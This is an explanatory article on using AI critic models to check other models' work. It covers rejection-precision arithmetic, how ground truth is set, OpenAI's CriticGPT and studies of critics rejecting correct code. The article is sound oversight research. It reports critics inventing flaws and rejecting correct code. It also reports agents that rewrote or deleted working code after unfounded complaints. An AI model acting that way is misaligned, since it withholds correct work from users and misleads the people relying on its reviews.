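# Which side errs when a critic model contradicts a producing model

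## What counts as a conflict, and how to tell who was right

Software developers and AI companies increasingly use one AI model to check the work of another. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, writes some code, a proof or an answer to a question. A second model, or a second copy of the same one, then reports whether the result is correct. The practice has spread because models now produce work faster than people can read it. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that by October 2025 OpenAI's automatic code reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside the company.

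When a critic model rejects a producing model's output, someone has to work out which model is mistaken, often without the time or expertise to redo the task. The answer depends on how good the critic is, but it also depends heavily on how often the producing model errs.

The model that wrote the work is the *producer*, and the model that checks it is the *critic*. A *conflict* occurs when the critic rejects work that the producer submitted as correct. Suppose a teacher records a class's marks in a spreadsheet column, leaves absent pupils' cells blank, and asks for a formula that averages the marks of those who sat the test. The producer offers the AVERAGE function. The critic rejects it on the ground that blank cells count as zeros and lower the average. The producer is right, because AVERAGE skips blank cells. If the teacher had typed a 0 for each absent pupil, the same formula would have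 been wrong and the critic would have been right to reject it.

### The four outcomes of a review

The work is either correct or wrong, and the critic either accepts or rejects it.

| | Critic accepts | Critic rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Work is correct** | Correct acceptance (no conflict) | False alarm (conflict, producer right) |
| **Work is wrong** | Missed error (no conflict) | Detected error (conflict, critic right) |

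The *false-alarm rate* is the share of correct work that the critic rejects. The *missed-error rate* is the share of wrong work that it accepts, and the *detection rate* is one minus the missed-error rate.

All the conflicts are in the right-hand column. When the critic misses an error, the two models agree and the work goes through, just as when it correctly accepts good work. Counting only conflicts therefore leaves out missed errors, and a critic that rarely objects can look excellent. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested tools that check whether the entries in a bibliography describe real publications. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged only 5% of the genuine references. About 54% of the test entries were faulty, so roughly 92% of its flags were right, but it missed more than half of the faulty references.

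Two models can also agree because they make the same mistake, so a critic's failure to find an error doesn't establish that a claim is correct. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), an account of using AI agents for economic theory, gives the example of a flawed lemma that both the proposing and the verifying model accept.

### How often the critic is right in a conflict

The critic's *rejection precision* is the share of its rejections in which the work was wrong. Calculating it requires the critic's detection rate d, its false-alarm rate f, and the *producer's error rate* e, which is the share of the producer's work that is wrong before review.

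Of all the work, a share e is wrong, and the critic rejects a fraction d of that, which gives e·d. The remaining 1 − e is correct, and the critic rejects a fraction f of it, which gives (1 − e)·f. Together these two amounts make up all the conflicts, so

rejection precision = e·d / (e·d + (1 − e)·f).

The critic is right in more than half of conflicts when e·d exceeds (1 − e)·f. Rearranged, that condition is

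e > f / (d + f).

A fairly good critic might detect 80% of errors and reject 10% of correct work. Its threshold would then be 0.1 / 0.9, or about 11%. The table shows this critic's results on 1,000 pieces of work from each of four producers.

| Producer's error rate | Detected errors | False alarms | Rejection precision | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 50 | 89% | 100 |
| 20% | 160 | 80 | 67% | 40 |
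| 10% | 80 | 90 | 47% | 20 |
| 2% | 16 | 98 | 14% | 4 |

The critic is the same in every row, but its objections are usually right for the first producer and usually wrong for the last. This is because the last producer seldom errs, leaving the critic few errors to find and much correct work to reject by mistake. Whether a critic is reliable therefore depends on the producer it is checking.

The false-alarm rate matters more here than the detection rate. If the example critic caught every error, its threshold would fall only from 11% to 9%. Halving its false-alarm rate instead would lower the threshold to 6%.

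Precision collapses in the same way when the formula uses measured rates from citation checking. In tests by Kim and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 caught about 91% of faulty references and flagged about 15% of genuine ones. On their benchmark, where more than half the entries are faulty, the formula gives a precision of about 87%. If only 2% of references were faulty, precision would be 11%, or one real fault in every nine flags. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, which flags references less readily, it would be one in six.

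Many benchmarks have this problem because researchers often test critics on equal amounts of correct and wrong work. This makes the two error rates easy to measure but fixes e near 50%. For instance, in *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave their critics four correct and four wrong answers to each problem where possible. Precision measured on such a set overstates how precise a critic will be with a producer that errs less often.

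The formula also wrongly treats d and f as fixed. Zhou and colleagues found that stronger producers make errors that are harder to detect, so a better producer can lower the critic's precision both by making fewer errors and by making subtler ones.

Adding critics raises false alarms and may not catch the errors that existing critics miss. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (Gutiérrez, 2026) derives the same expression with an extra term for blind spots shared by a whole family of critics. If a share c of the errors falls in the blind spot, the family's detection rate is multiplied by 1 − c, and adding more critics from that family cannot recover the loss. If three copies of the example critic erred independently and any one of them could reject the work, together they would detect 99% of errors but reject 27% of correct work. Against a producer with a 10% error rate, their precision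 would be 29%, compared with 47% for a single critic.

As producers improve, a critic's approval becomes safer to rely on, while its objections become less so. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) gives the corresponding formula for the share of accepted work that is correct. In the letters used above, it is (1 − e)(1 − f) / ((1 − e)(1 − f) + e(1 − d)). For the example critic, the share is 82% when the producer errs half the time and 99.5% when it errs 2% of the time.

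A critic that is wrong in most conflicts may still be useful. Trębacz and colleagues value a review comment as the chance that it is right times what the fix saves, minus the effort of checking it, minus the chance that it is wrong times the damage of a false alarm. A critic with 47% precision could be well worth using on software that moves money but a nuisance on a private research notebook.

### How a critic goes wrong, and why its reasons matter

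The teacher's formula can illustrate three kinds of false alarm. A *hallucinated flaw* is a reported defect that the work does not have, such as counting blank cells as zeros. A *nitpick* is a remark that is true, or a matter of taste, but does not show that the work is wrong. For example, the critic might prefer a named range to a plain cell address, which does harm only if the critic rejects the formula over it. The critic may also hold the work to a requirement that is not in the task, such as giving the average to one decimal place. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) includes this third kind in its taxonomy of rejections of correct code.

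Developers' reasons for rejecting a critic's comments vary with what the comments are about. In *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied how developers replied to CodeRabbit, a commercial tool that comments on proposed code changes. Of the comments about functional defects that got a reply, developers rejected 35.8% as invalid, a label that covers false alarms as well as redundant and out-of-scope suggestions. Of the comments about maintainability, they rejected 31.6% for clashing with the project's coding practices and 25.1% as invalid.

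Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, found almost no invented defects. They had three Claude 5.5 models, which could run the code, review 90 patches (proposed fixes) to the web framework Django. Of the 27 false alarms, only one described a defect that does not occur. Eighteen described real defects that the project's own official fix shares, and five described real defects outside what the task asked for. Language models sorted the false alarms and no person checked the results, so the exact counts are uncertain. Running the code can expose an invented defect, but deciding whether a reviewer has asked for too much requires judging what the task meant.

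A critic delivers a verdict and a reason, and either can be right without the other. For example, a critic that rejects most of what it sees will catch most bugs by accident. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) had twelve models review small circuit designs in the hardware language Verilog, then audited the reasons behind all 1,309 rejections of buggy designs. Overall, 94% of the reasons named the real defect, but the weakest critic, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, rejected 74% of the buggy designs and correctly explained only 41%.

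In one of these cases both sides were wrong. The design had a faulty reset. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 rejected it, but they objected to a language construct that is legal, and neither mentioned the reset. The usual scoring counts both critics as right, yet an engineer who followed either one would have changed a working line and left the bug in place. Both sides can also be wrong when a critic supplies its own answer. If the producer's total is 12, the critic's is 15 and the true total is 14, the critic is right to reject the producer's answer, but its correction is wrong.

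The reverse case, a sound reason with a mistaken verdict, never appears as a conflict. Across the settings that Shen and colleagues tried, critics accepted wrong patches 290 times. In 111 of those reviews, the critic identified the defect that made the patch wrong in its written feedback but judged that it did not matter. Sometimes the verdict and the reasoning contradict each other. In 15 responses that Mahmud collected, a model gave its verdict first, then worked through the logic and reached the opposite conclusion.

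### What settles who was right

To score a conflict, a researcher needs a *reference standard*, which is whatever they accept as the truth about the work. Every standard in common use is sometimes wrong, and some of these errors systematically favour either the critic or the producer.

For code, the usual standard is a set of tests that the critic does not see. These tests can be too weak, too strict or broken. Mahmud found that 6 of 120 supposedly buggy designs were logically equivalent to the correct version and failed only because of quirks in the simulator. Those six accounted for 59 of the 118 errors that critics seemed to miss, so half of the apparent misses were due to a faulty standard. Some test suites also contradict the task description they are meant to enforce.

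Shen and colleagues labeled their 90 patches with a strengthened test suite, then rechecked every label against written rules and changed 11. Eight patches went from wrong to correct, seven of them because the failing test checked an implementation detail that the task had never specified, such as the name of a helper function or the text of a message. Three went from correct to wrong because the patch mishandled an input that no test covered. After these corrections, 55 patches counted as wrong, and 52 of them failed a test. A model reviewed those 52 and classified 32 as failing a test of something the task did not require. A critic that accepts one of those 32 patches is wrong according to the tests, but its decision may be reasonable given what the task asked for.

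Researchers can correct bad labels by hand, but they have to check all of them. If they review only the cases where the critic disagrees with the label, each label they change turns a critic's mistake into a success, while the bad labels the critic agreed with stay in place. The critic's score can then only rise. Shen and colleagues call this discrepant analysis, and they rechecked all 90 patches to avoid it.

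In mathematics and question answering, the standard for who was right is often an answer key, a list of correct final answers. A key is easy to use and hard to dispute, but it ignores how the producer reached the answer. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), a critic examined 195 solutions with correct final answers and refuted the reasoning in 181 of them. People reviewed 20 of the critic's verdicts, including eight refutations, and agreed with all 20. That is a small check on 181 refutations, and the researchers had selected the solutions for audit, so the share refuted is weak evidence about geometry solutions in general. The result does show that a key can mislead when the task is to give a sound proof, because a critic may be right to reject a solution that the key marks as correct.

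Where no test or answer key exists, experts have to decide who was right. They can weigh the reasoning, but correctness then becomes a matter of degree. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes a system that attempts open mathematical problems and sends its solutions to human referees. On one problem, the system's critic rejected the solution at every stage, but the referees judged the result correct up to minor revisions. Whether the critic raised a false alarm depends on whether a proof that needs minor revisions counts as correct. The verdict can also depend on what the judge has seen. One model's assessment of a submission changed from minor revisions to major revisions after it saw a human solution to the same problem.

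Even a plain factual check needs an agreed definition of an error. A citation to a real paper with the wrong conference is inaccurate, but people disagree about whether it is a fabrication. When Kim and colleagues rescored such cases, a different checker ranked first.

Experts can also judge only what they are shown. Trębacz and colleagues tested their reviewer on issues that people had already identified, and they note that such a set cannot show whether anything new the reviewer finds is correct.

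**The author's response.** Companies that run critics on live projects seldom have tests or experts available, so they look at what the code's author did after the critic commented. At OpenAI, according to Trębacz and colleagues, authors changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, often with the help of OpenAI's coding model, Codex. This is the weakest of the four standards because authors readily act on trivial remarks, which then count as wins for the critic. In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026), a study of how developers respond to AI review comments, the comments with no explanation had the highest resolution rate, 83.7%, and most of them concerned surface matters such as documentation and naming.

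An author's decision to revise is even weaker evidence that the critic was right when the author is a model. Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, describes an agent whose code passed all 153 tests. After a complaint that named no failing case, the agent rewrote the code, and three of the tests then failed. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) reports on agents told to review and fix code changes that were already correct. Claude Haiku 4.5 left the code alone in 9 of 25 runs. Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.1 changed it in every run, and Fable deleted the new feature in five.

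Developers' written replies carry more information than their edits, but few comments get a reply. In the projects that Lin and colleagues studied, CodeRabbit left 332,693 comments. Developers answered 31,073 and rejected 56.3% of those. Nobody knows how many of the unanswered comments they would have rejected, and a developer who rejects a comment is judging a dispute about their own code.

### Two opposite meanings of "false positive"

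The term "false positive" can also confuse readers of the original papers, because a "positive" is whatever the researcher is looking for. When the researcher is looking for bugs, a rejection is the positive, so a false positive is a rejection of correct work. When the researcher is looking for correct answers, a false positive is an acceptance of wrong work.

Both conventions are common, even for nearly identical tasks. Mahmud asked models whether code meets its specification, as did Jin and Chen, but they use the term in opposite senses. Kim and colleagues use it as Mahmud does, and so does *Theorist Toolbox*. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* uses it as Jin and Chen do, as does *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), where a fabricated objection to a correct answer is a false negative. Zhou and colleagues also count accepting a correct answer as a true positive.

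Similar false-positive rates can describe opposite errors. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports an average rate of 71% for models that check answers about medical images, meaning that they accept most wrong answers. Kim and colleagues report a rate of 70% for DeepSeek-V3.2 as a citation checker, meaning that it rejects most genuine references. The following sections label every such figure as a false alarm or a missed error, regardless of the term used in its source.

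## CriticGPT: OpenAI's 2024 critic of ChatGPT's code

In June 2024 OpenAI announced CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 it had trained to find mistakes in code written by ChatGPT. Both models have long been superseded. OpenAI built CriticGPT for simpler tasks than its later code reviewer handles, and Trębacz and colleagues judged it unsuitable for practical deployment. CriticGPT is still a useful starting point because *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) measured how often a critic finds a real bug separately from how often it invents one.

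OpenAI wanted the critic to help train ChatGPT. ChatGPT learned partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which contractors compare a model's answers and a second network, the *reward model*, learns to predict their preferences. Training then pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. If contractors overlook a mistake, a wrong answer can score highly. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), ChatGPT's mistakes were becoming subtler and so harder for contractors to spot. The critic would point them out, and a person would still make the final decision.

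Saunders, Yeh and colleagues had explored a similar idea at OpenAI in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They trained models both to summarise some aspect of a text and to criticise the summaries. People who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. That critic learned by imitating human-written critiques. CriticGPT's developers added reinforcement learning, used a larger model and moved to code that ChatGPT's users had asked for.

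### Training on planted bugs

Most of the training data came from a step that McAleese and colleagues call tampering. A contractor took a ChatGPT answer that was mostly Python code, inserted a subtle bug, and then described the bug as if reporting it in a code review.

OpenAI asked contractors for bugs that an existing critic missed in at least one of three attempts, and let them run that critic on the altered code to check. OpenAI did not enforce this rule strictly, but the bugs still became noticeably harder to find for both the researchers and the critics. The company also updated the contractors' critic twice, so the contractors aimed many of the bugs at ChatGPT's weaknesses and many others at those of an early CriticGPT.

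The same contractor next ranked four critiques of the altered code, three written by models and one drawn from the contractor's own description of the bug. A reward model learned to predict these rankings, and PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

Planting the bugs made the comparisons much easier to judge. A contractor who has just inserted a bug can see whether a critique mentions it. With unaltered code, the contractor may not know whether an obscure complaint is true, or may miss a serious problem that every critique omits. Many unaltered answers also contain no serious problem. When McAleese and colleagues trained critics only on critiques of unaltered code, the results were much worse, although GPT-4 scored that test instead of people. They suspect that contractors disagreed too often about such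 critiques for the reward model to learn well.

This method has a drawback for studying false alarms because most of the training code contained a planted bug, so the critic was trained on relatively little code that warranted no objection.

### Force Sampling Beam Search

A critique from CriticGPT consists of passages quoted from the answer, called highlights, each followed by a comment on what is wrong. The researchers wanted to control how many problems the critic raised without retraining it. Their method, *Force Sampling Beam Search*, generates many candidate critiques and picks the one with the highest value of

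reward-model score + length modifier × number of highlights.

The search starts by inserting the marker that opens a quotation, which forces the model to select part of the code and comment on it. The model produces four continuations, and the search keeps the two that the reward model scores highest. It then forces another quotation onto each of those two, with four continuations for each, and repeats this process for a total of four rounds. The first round yields four candidates and each later round yields eight, making 28 in all.

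The length modifier is the amount each highlight adds to a critique's total score, so a higher modifier favors longer critiques. Suppose one critique has two highlights and a reward-model score of 1.0, and another has five highlights and a score of 0.4. With a modifier of 0.1, the shorter critique scores higher, 1.2 to 0.9. Raising the modifier to 0.3 changes the totals to 1.6 and 1.9, so the longer one is chosen. McAleese and colleagues tried four settings, which produced averages of two, three, four and five highlights. Their standard version of CriticGPT used the setting that averaged four.

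The standard CriticGPT always flags something, because its search forces at least one highlight. If any flag counted as a rejection, its false-alarm rate on correct code would be 100%. It is therefore better understood as a generator of possible problems for a person to check than as a judge that accepts or rejects code. The researchers also tested a version without the search, which could report that it had found nothing.

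### Results on inserted and natural bugs

McAleese and colleagues tested the critics on two sets of faulty code. One contained bugs that contractors had deliberately inserted, and the other contained ChatGPT's own bugs, from answers that a contractor had marked down, citing a clear problem, during ordinary training work.

Both collections are unrepresentative. The inserted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to find, but people had invented them, so they may differ from the mistakes a model makes. They also resembled the bugs in CriticGPT's training data. The natural bugs were real model errors, but someone had already noticed each one, so the collection excluded the errors that contractors routinely overlook, which are the ones a critic is most needed for.

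The human comparison group came from the contractors who worked on ChatGPT's training. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and look things up, and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each critique. Other contractors then scored the critiques, four at a time, without knowing who or what had written them. On scales from 1 to 7, they answered separate questions about whether a critique

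- identified the known bug;
- missed any clear and severe problem;
- contained at least one nitpick;
- contained at least one "fake problem", meaning a hallucinated flaw.

They also rated how concise each critique was and how good it was overall.

The models found far more of the inserted bugs than the contractors. Judging from the charts, the various model critics caught very roughly 70 to 80% of them, with CriticGPT ahead of ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' lower detection rate mainly to shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs. They add that some people could surely outperform the models.

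Contractors preferred the model critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs. Natural bugs produced a smaller margin:

| Comparison on natural bugs | How often raters preferred the first |
|---|---|
| CriticGPT against a contractor alone | 62.8% |
| Contractor with CriticGPT against a contractor alone | 60.4% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% |

The reviewers rank in almost the opposite order when compared by how few hallucinated flaws and nitpicks they produced. Contractors working alone produced the fewest, followed by contractors with CriticGPT, CriticGPT alone, and ChatGPT. The paper shows these rates only in a bar chart, but McAleese and colleagues describe CriticGPT's rate as "still quite high" in absolute terms.

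In the combined teams, contractors started from a critique written by CriticGPT. They often deleted comments or left them unchanged, and less often added their own. The teams were about as thorough as CriticGPT alone but made fewer false claims, so the contractors' main contribution was filtering out bad objections. This did not make the critiques more popular with raters. The teams' 60.4% is slightly below CriticGPT's 62.8%, although the margins of error overlap.

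None of these results gives a false-alarm rate or a rejection precision, because every program in both collections had a known bug. A critic that rejected everything would have been right every time. The rate of hallucinated flaws measures only how often a critique of faulty code also contains a false complaint. This measurement is also fairly unreliable, since raters agreed much less on whether a critique contained an invented bug than on whether it had caught the known one.

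### Why critics that catch more bugs invent more

Throughout the project, critiques that made more claims were more likely to include the real bug and also more likely to include a false one. This is partly because each added claim is another chance to be right or wrong. If each comment independently had a 25% chance of describing the real bug and a 15% chance of describing a nonexistent one, a critique with two comments would catch the real bug 44% of the time and include a false one 28% of the time. With four comments, the figures would be 68% and 48%. The tradeoff is probably worse for real critics, because a model that raises its most obvious concerns first has only doubtful ones left to add.

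Critique length is one way to adjust how much evidence the critic needs before it objects, and training is another. Reinforcement learning without the search made CriticGPT more cautious. Its comments were more often true, but it could be less thorough than ChatGPT on natural bugs. It had also learned not to report several kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs.

A critic can become more thorough and more accurate at once, instead of trading one for the other. McAleese and colleagues trained a version of ChatGPT with computing resources closer to CriticGPT's, and CriticGPT without the search was both more thorough and more accurate. They also estimated that ChatGPT would have needed around 30 times as much initial training to match CriticGPT at finding inserted bugs. They did not know which balance of thoroughness and accuracy would be best for training ChatGPT, because finding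 out would have meant repeating the whole data collection at each setting.

In one published example, CriticGPT found a real security hole in ChatGPT's code but also raised weak objections. The task was to write a function that opens a file but refuses any file outside a directory named "/safedir". ChatGPT's function checked whether the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that a similarly named directory would pass this check, as would a symbolic link (a file that redirects to another location). It also objected that the function opened files only for reading, although the task had not asked for writing, and that printing error messages could expose sensitive information. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that CriticGPT overstated these other issues.

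Even the good comment needed checking. CriticGPT suggested comparing the paths with Python's commonpath function or a more robust method. Commonpath would stop the trick with similar names but not the symbolic link, because neither it nor the rest of ChatGPT's code works out where a link leads.

### The test on "flawless" answers

Only one of the experiments put the critic in conflict with work that someone had judged good. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT, without the search, on a large share of the ChatGPT training answers that a first annotator had rated "flawless". Most of these answers were not code, so the critic was working outside the area it was trained in.

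Whenever CriticGPT raised a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor reported that CriticGPT had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. Separately, second contractors read "flawless" answers without a critique and gave them similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

The study's closest measure of rejection precision is the 24% of reviewed conflicts in which CriticGPT was clearly right. The paper's abstract mentions hundreds of errors found this way, which implies at least 800 or so reviewed conflicts.

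It did not necessarily raise a false alarm in the other 76%. Those cases could include

- hallucinated flaws;
- nitpicks;
- real flaws too small to lower the rating much;
- serious flaws that the reviewer failed to recognise, even with the critique's help;
- answers that were bad for a reason the critique did not mention.

McAleese and colleagues do not say how the cases divide among these groups. If the reviewers were right whenever they sided with the critic, at most 76% of the conflicts were false alarms. If the critiques misled some reviewers into agreeing, the share could be higher.

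The 76% is also a poor measure of how often CriticGPT rejects correct work, because the paper does not report how many "flawless" answers CriticGPT accepted. Suppose it objected to 1,000 answers and the 760 objections that were not upheld were all false alarms. It would have rejected about 8% of the correct answers if it had examined 10,000 answers in total, but at least three-quarters of them if it had examined 1,250. No one reviewed the answers it accepted, so how often it misses errors is also unknown.

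Reviewers in the 24% group found a serious flaw four times as often as those in the 6% group, but they read only answers that CriticGPT had objected to, and they had its critique in front of them. The higher rate could come from CriticGPT picking out the worse answers, from its critiques drawing attention to flaws that reviewers would otherwise miss, or from reviewers accepting complaints that were wrong.

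How good CriticGPT was at picking out bad answers depends on how many "flawless" answers really had serious flaws. Unaided readers found 6%, but they probably overlooked some of the same flaws as the first annotator. They may also have marked down a few answers that were fine. The precision formula shows how much this matters. Taking 24% as the precision, it gives the ratio between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate for any assumed share of flawed answers:

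| Share of "flawless" answers with a serious flaw | Detection rate ÷ false-alarm rate | False-alarm rate if the critic detects 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 4.9 | 16% |
| 12% | 2.3 | 35% |
| 24% | 1.0 | 80% |

In the first row, CriticGPT is nearly five times as likely to object to a flawed answer as to a sound one. In the last row, it objects to both equally often, so it can't tell them apart, but its critiques could still help by showing people flaws they had missed. The published figures are consistent with every row. An extra group of contractors who read the flagged answers without the critiques would have separated the effect of choosing the answers from the effect of showing the critiques.

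Another reason for the low precision is that the first annotator had already removed the answers with obvious mistakes, which lowered the producer's error rate. If the ratio in the first row held elsewhere, CriticGPT would be right in about 68% of conflicts with a producer that erred 30% of the time.

A critique points the reader to one passage and gives a reason for thinking it wrong. A reviewer who cannot easily check the reason may defer to it, particularly when asked whether the critique has found a problem. OpenAI acknowledged that trainers sometimes made labeling mistakes after seeing hallucinated problems, but did not say how often.

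Saunders and colleagues had worried about the same effect and tested for it. They asked people to write deliberately misleading summaries and record the flaw they had hidden. Other people then criticised the summaries, and found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with a model's help and 27% of the time without it. The summary writers judged 71% of the criticisms made with help to be valid, and 73% of those made without, so the model's help did not make people noticeably less discriminating.

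People did write more criticisms with help, so the number of invalid ones still rose. The averages imply an increase from about 0.23 to 0.39 invalid criticisms per summary, while valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96. The check is also only indirect evidence about CriticGPT. According to OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), people needed only about ten minutes to evaluate one of these summaries. They could compare a complaint with the original text, whereas a complaint about a technical answer may require knowledge the reviewer lacks.

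Ranking critiques by reward model score might raise the 24%, which is an average over strong and weak objections. When McAleese and colleagues used their reward model to put the highest-scoring critiques first, reviewers were more likely to find a real problem and saw fewer hallucinated ones, which suggests that the scores partly separated strong objections from weak ones.

### Larger models and harder errors

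Saunders and colleagues also compared five models of increasing capability, each of which criticised its own summaries, so that producer and critic improved together. The larger models' summaries were harder to criticise, partly because they were better. People found nothing to object to in fewer than 15% of the weakest models' summaries, compared with more than 30% of the best models'. But even among summaries in which a person had found a flaw, critics were less likely to write a helpful critique when a larger model had produced the summary. Zhou and colleagues later measured the same tendency in other tasks.

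The larger models still criticised their own work more successfully than the smaller models did, because their skill as critics grew faster than their errors became harder to find. Saunders and colleagues were cautious about extending this trend, which they had no strong reason to think was fundamental. It was less consistent on four artificial tasks, such as adding six-digit numbers and alphabetising words, where a program could check every answer.

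They also found that models could often tell that an answer was flawed without being able to explain why, and this gap did not clearly shrink in larger models. The opposite also occurred with CriticGPT. McAleese and colleagues trained separate models to predict only whether a contractor had tampered with code. In the tenth of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, critics still described the inserted bug about 54% of the time. Even closely related models can evidently draw on different knowledge when one gives only a verdict and the other writes a critique.

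The hardest evaluation of OpenAI's critics used programming-contest problems, where a test suite could show which solutions were correct. McAleese and colleagues sampled ChatGPT many times on difficult problems and paired solutions that passed the tests with solutions that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution from each pair and could not run the code. They did not do significantly better when shown a model's critique of each solution.

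The critic in this test was an early version that worked without the search. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the test also favored ChatGPT. ChatGPT had many attempts at each problem, which gave the researchers plenty of failed solutions convincing enough to be hard for a human to judge. The critic had only one attempt at each solution and could not find the bugs.

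## Correct code rejected by models that only read it

CriticGPT's developers tested it almost entirely on code with known bugs, which left open how often a critic rejects correct code. In *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, Jin and Chen (2025) gave three models short Python functions, all of them correct, with a description of each task, and asked whether the code met the description. The models could read the code but not run it. On one set of problems, GPT-4o rejected 48% of the functions when asked only for a verdict, and 89% when also asked for an explanation and a fix.

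Jin and Chen's 2026 follow-up, *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, paired every correct function with a buggy version of it, because tests on correct code alone cannot show whether a critic is bad at telling correct code from buggy code or merely strict.

### The paired test

The follow-up uses more than 700 tasks from three public collections. HumanEval has 164 hand-written programming problems, MBPP has around 500 basic Python exercises, and QuixBugs has 40 classic algorithms. QuixBugs includes a faulty version of each program, and Jin and Chen took bugs for the other two from existing collections. One buggy function should count the digits of a number by removing them one at a time until the number reaches 0, but its loop stops at 12.

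Five models acted as critics: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two smaller open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 3.1 24B. Each received the task description and one version of the code, under three prompts. The first requested only a yes or no. The second added a short explanation after the answer. The third requested a yes or no and, if the answer was no, an explanation and then a fix. It also told the model to ignore indentation errors and missing type hints.

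| Critic | Prompt | HumanEval: false alarms | HumanEval: missed errors | MBPP: false alarms | MBPP: missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Verdict | 26.2% | 2.4% | 35.9% | 3.7% |
| | + explanation | 58.5% | 0% | 74.1% | 0% |
| | + fix | 73.2% | 0% | 87.9% | near 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Verdict | 25.6% | 8.5% | 34.7% | 10.3% |
| | + explanation | 23.2% | 7.3% | 35.1% | 11.1% |
| | + fix | 34.1% | 5.5% | 39.6% | 7.7% |
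| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Verdict | 26.2% | 2.4% | 58.5% | 6.6% |
| | + explanation | 34.1% | 1.2% | 55.7% | 6.9% |
| | + fix | 36.0% | 0.6% | 62.3% | 5.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Verdict | 57.3% | 17.1% | 74.7% | 3.6% |
| | + explanation | 86.6% | 6.7% | 91.9% | 0.4% |
| | + fix | 84.1% | 6.1% | 88.2% | 1.9% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | Verdict | 35.9% | 6.7% | 60.9% | 5.3% |
| | + explanation | 31.1% | 14.6% | 47.8% | 7.1% |
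| | + fix | 48.8% | 4.9% | 74.3% | 4.3% |

In every row, the critic rejected correct code far more often than it accepted buggy code. The lowest false-alarm rate in the table is 23%. Missed errors were more common on QuixBugs, where Mistral accepted 40% of the buggy programs under the first two prompts. QuixBugs has only 40 tasks, so each program changes a rate by 2.5 points.

Every critic also raised more false alarms on MBPP than on HumanEval, whichever prompt it had, probably in part because MBPP's tasks are vaguer. An MBPP description is often a single sentence, whereas a HumanEval description usually includes sample inputs and outputs. Jin and Chen acknowledge that a reference solution may follow only one of several reasonable readings of its task, so a critic that follows another is counted as wrong.

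### Why the longer prompts changed the verdicts

Jin and Chen attribute the extra rejections to over-correction, their term for a model's tendency to assume that the code has a defect when it has to justify its answer and then patch the code. In these prompts, the model gave its yes or no before its explanation, so the request for an explanation could have influenced the verdict, but the explanation itself could not. The results therefore do not show that careful reasoning makes a critic worse.

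The third prompt also gives the model two further tasks if it answers no and none if it answers yes, which may suggest that no is the expected answer.

If longer prompts simply make critics stricter, false alarms should rise and missed errors should fall as the prompt grows. GPT-4o fits this pattern well, but its added false alarms far outnumbered the additional bugs it caught because it had missed so few to begin with. On MBPP, the full prompt eliminated nearly all of its 19 missed errors but increased its false alarms from 184 to 451, about 14 more for each additional bug caught. On HumanEval, it caught 4 more bugs and raised 77 more false alarms.

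The other models fit the pattern less well. Claude became somewhat stricter on HumanEval, but on MBPP the request for an explanation slightly lowered its false alarms. For Mistral, the request lowered the false-alarm rate on all three collections, and missed errors on HumanEval more than doubled. Gemini hardly reacted to the request, while Llama reacted strongly, then became slightly less strict when the prompt also asked for a fix. On QuixBugs, the full prompt left Llama rejecting 77.5% of the correct programs and 70% of the buggy ones. Because these rates are so close, they reflect an inability to tell correct programs from buggy ones more than strictness.

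Requesting a fix raised the false-alarm rate more consistently than requesting an explanation. The rate was higher with the fix prompt than with the explanation prompt in 12 of 15 comparisons, on all three collections for every model except Llama. Adding the explanation to the bare verdict raised the rate in only 8 of 15.

Some of these differences are too small to trust. When Jin and Chen ran the full prompt again for a later experiment, Gemini's false-alarm rate on HumanEval was 25.0% instead of 34.1%, and its rate did not exceed its bare-verdict rate on any collection. Claude's rate on HumanEval rose by ten points. GPT-4o's rates stayed within three points of the first run, so the longer prompt's effect on GPT-4o looks real, while its effect on Gemini may not be. The bare-verdict figures also vary between the two studies. GPT-4o rejected 48% of the correct HumanEval solutions in the first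 and 26% in the second.

The 2025 study gives another reason to blame the fix rather than the reasoning. Jin and Chen tried two longer prompts that dropped the fix and put the analysis before the verdict. In one, the model listed the task's requirements and checked the code against each. In the other, it described what the program should do and what the code does, then compared the two. The second prompt cut GPT-4o's false alarm rate from 48% to 15% on HumanEval and from 38% to 10% on QuixBugs.

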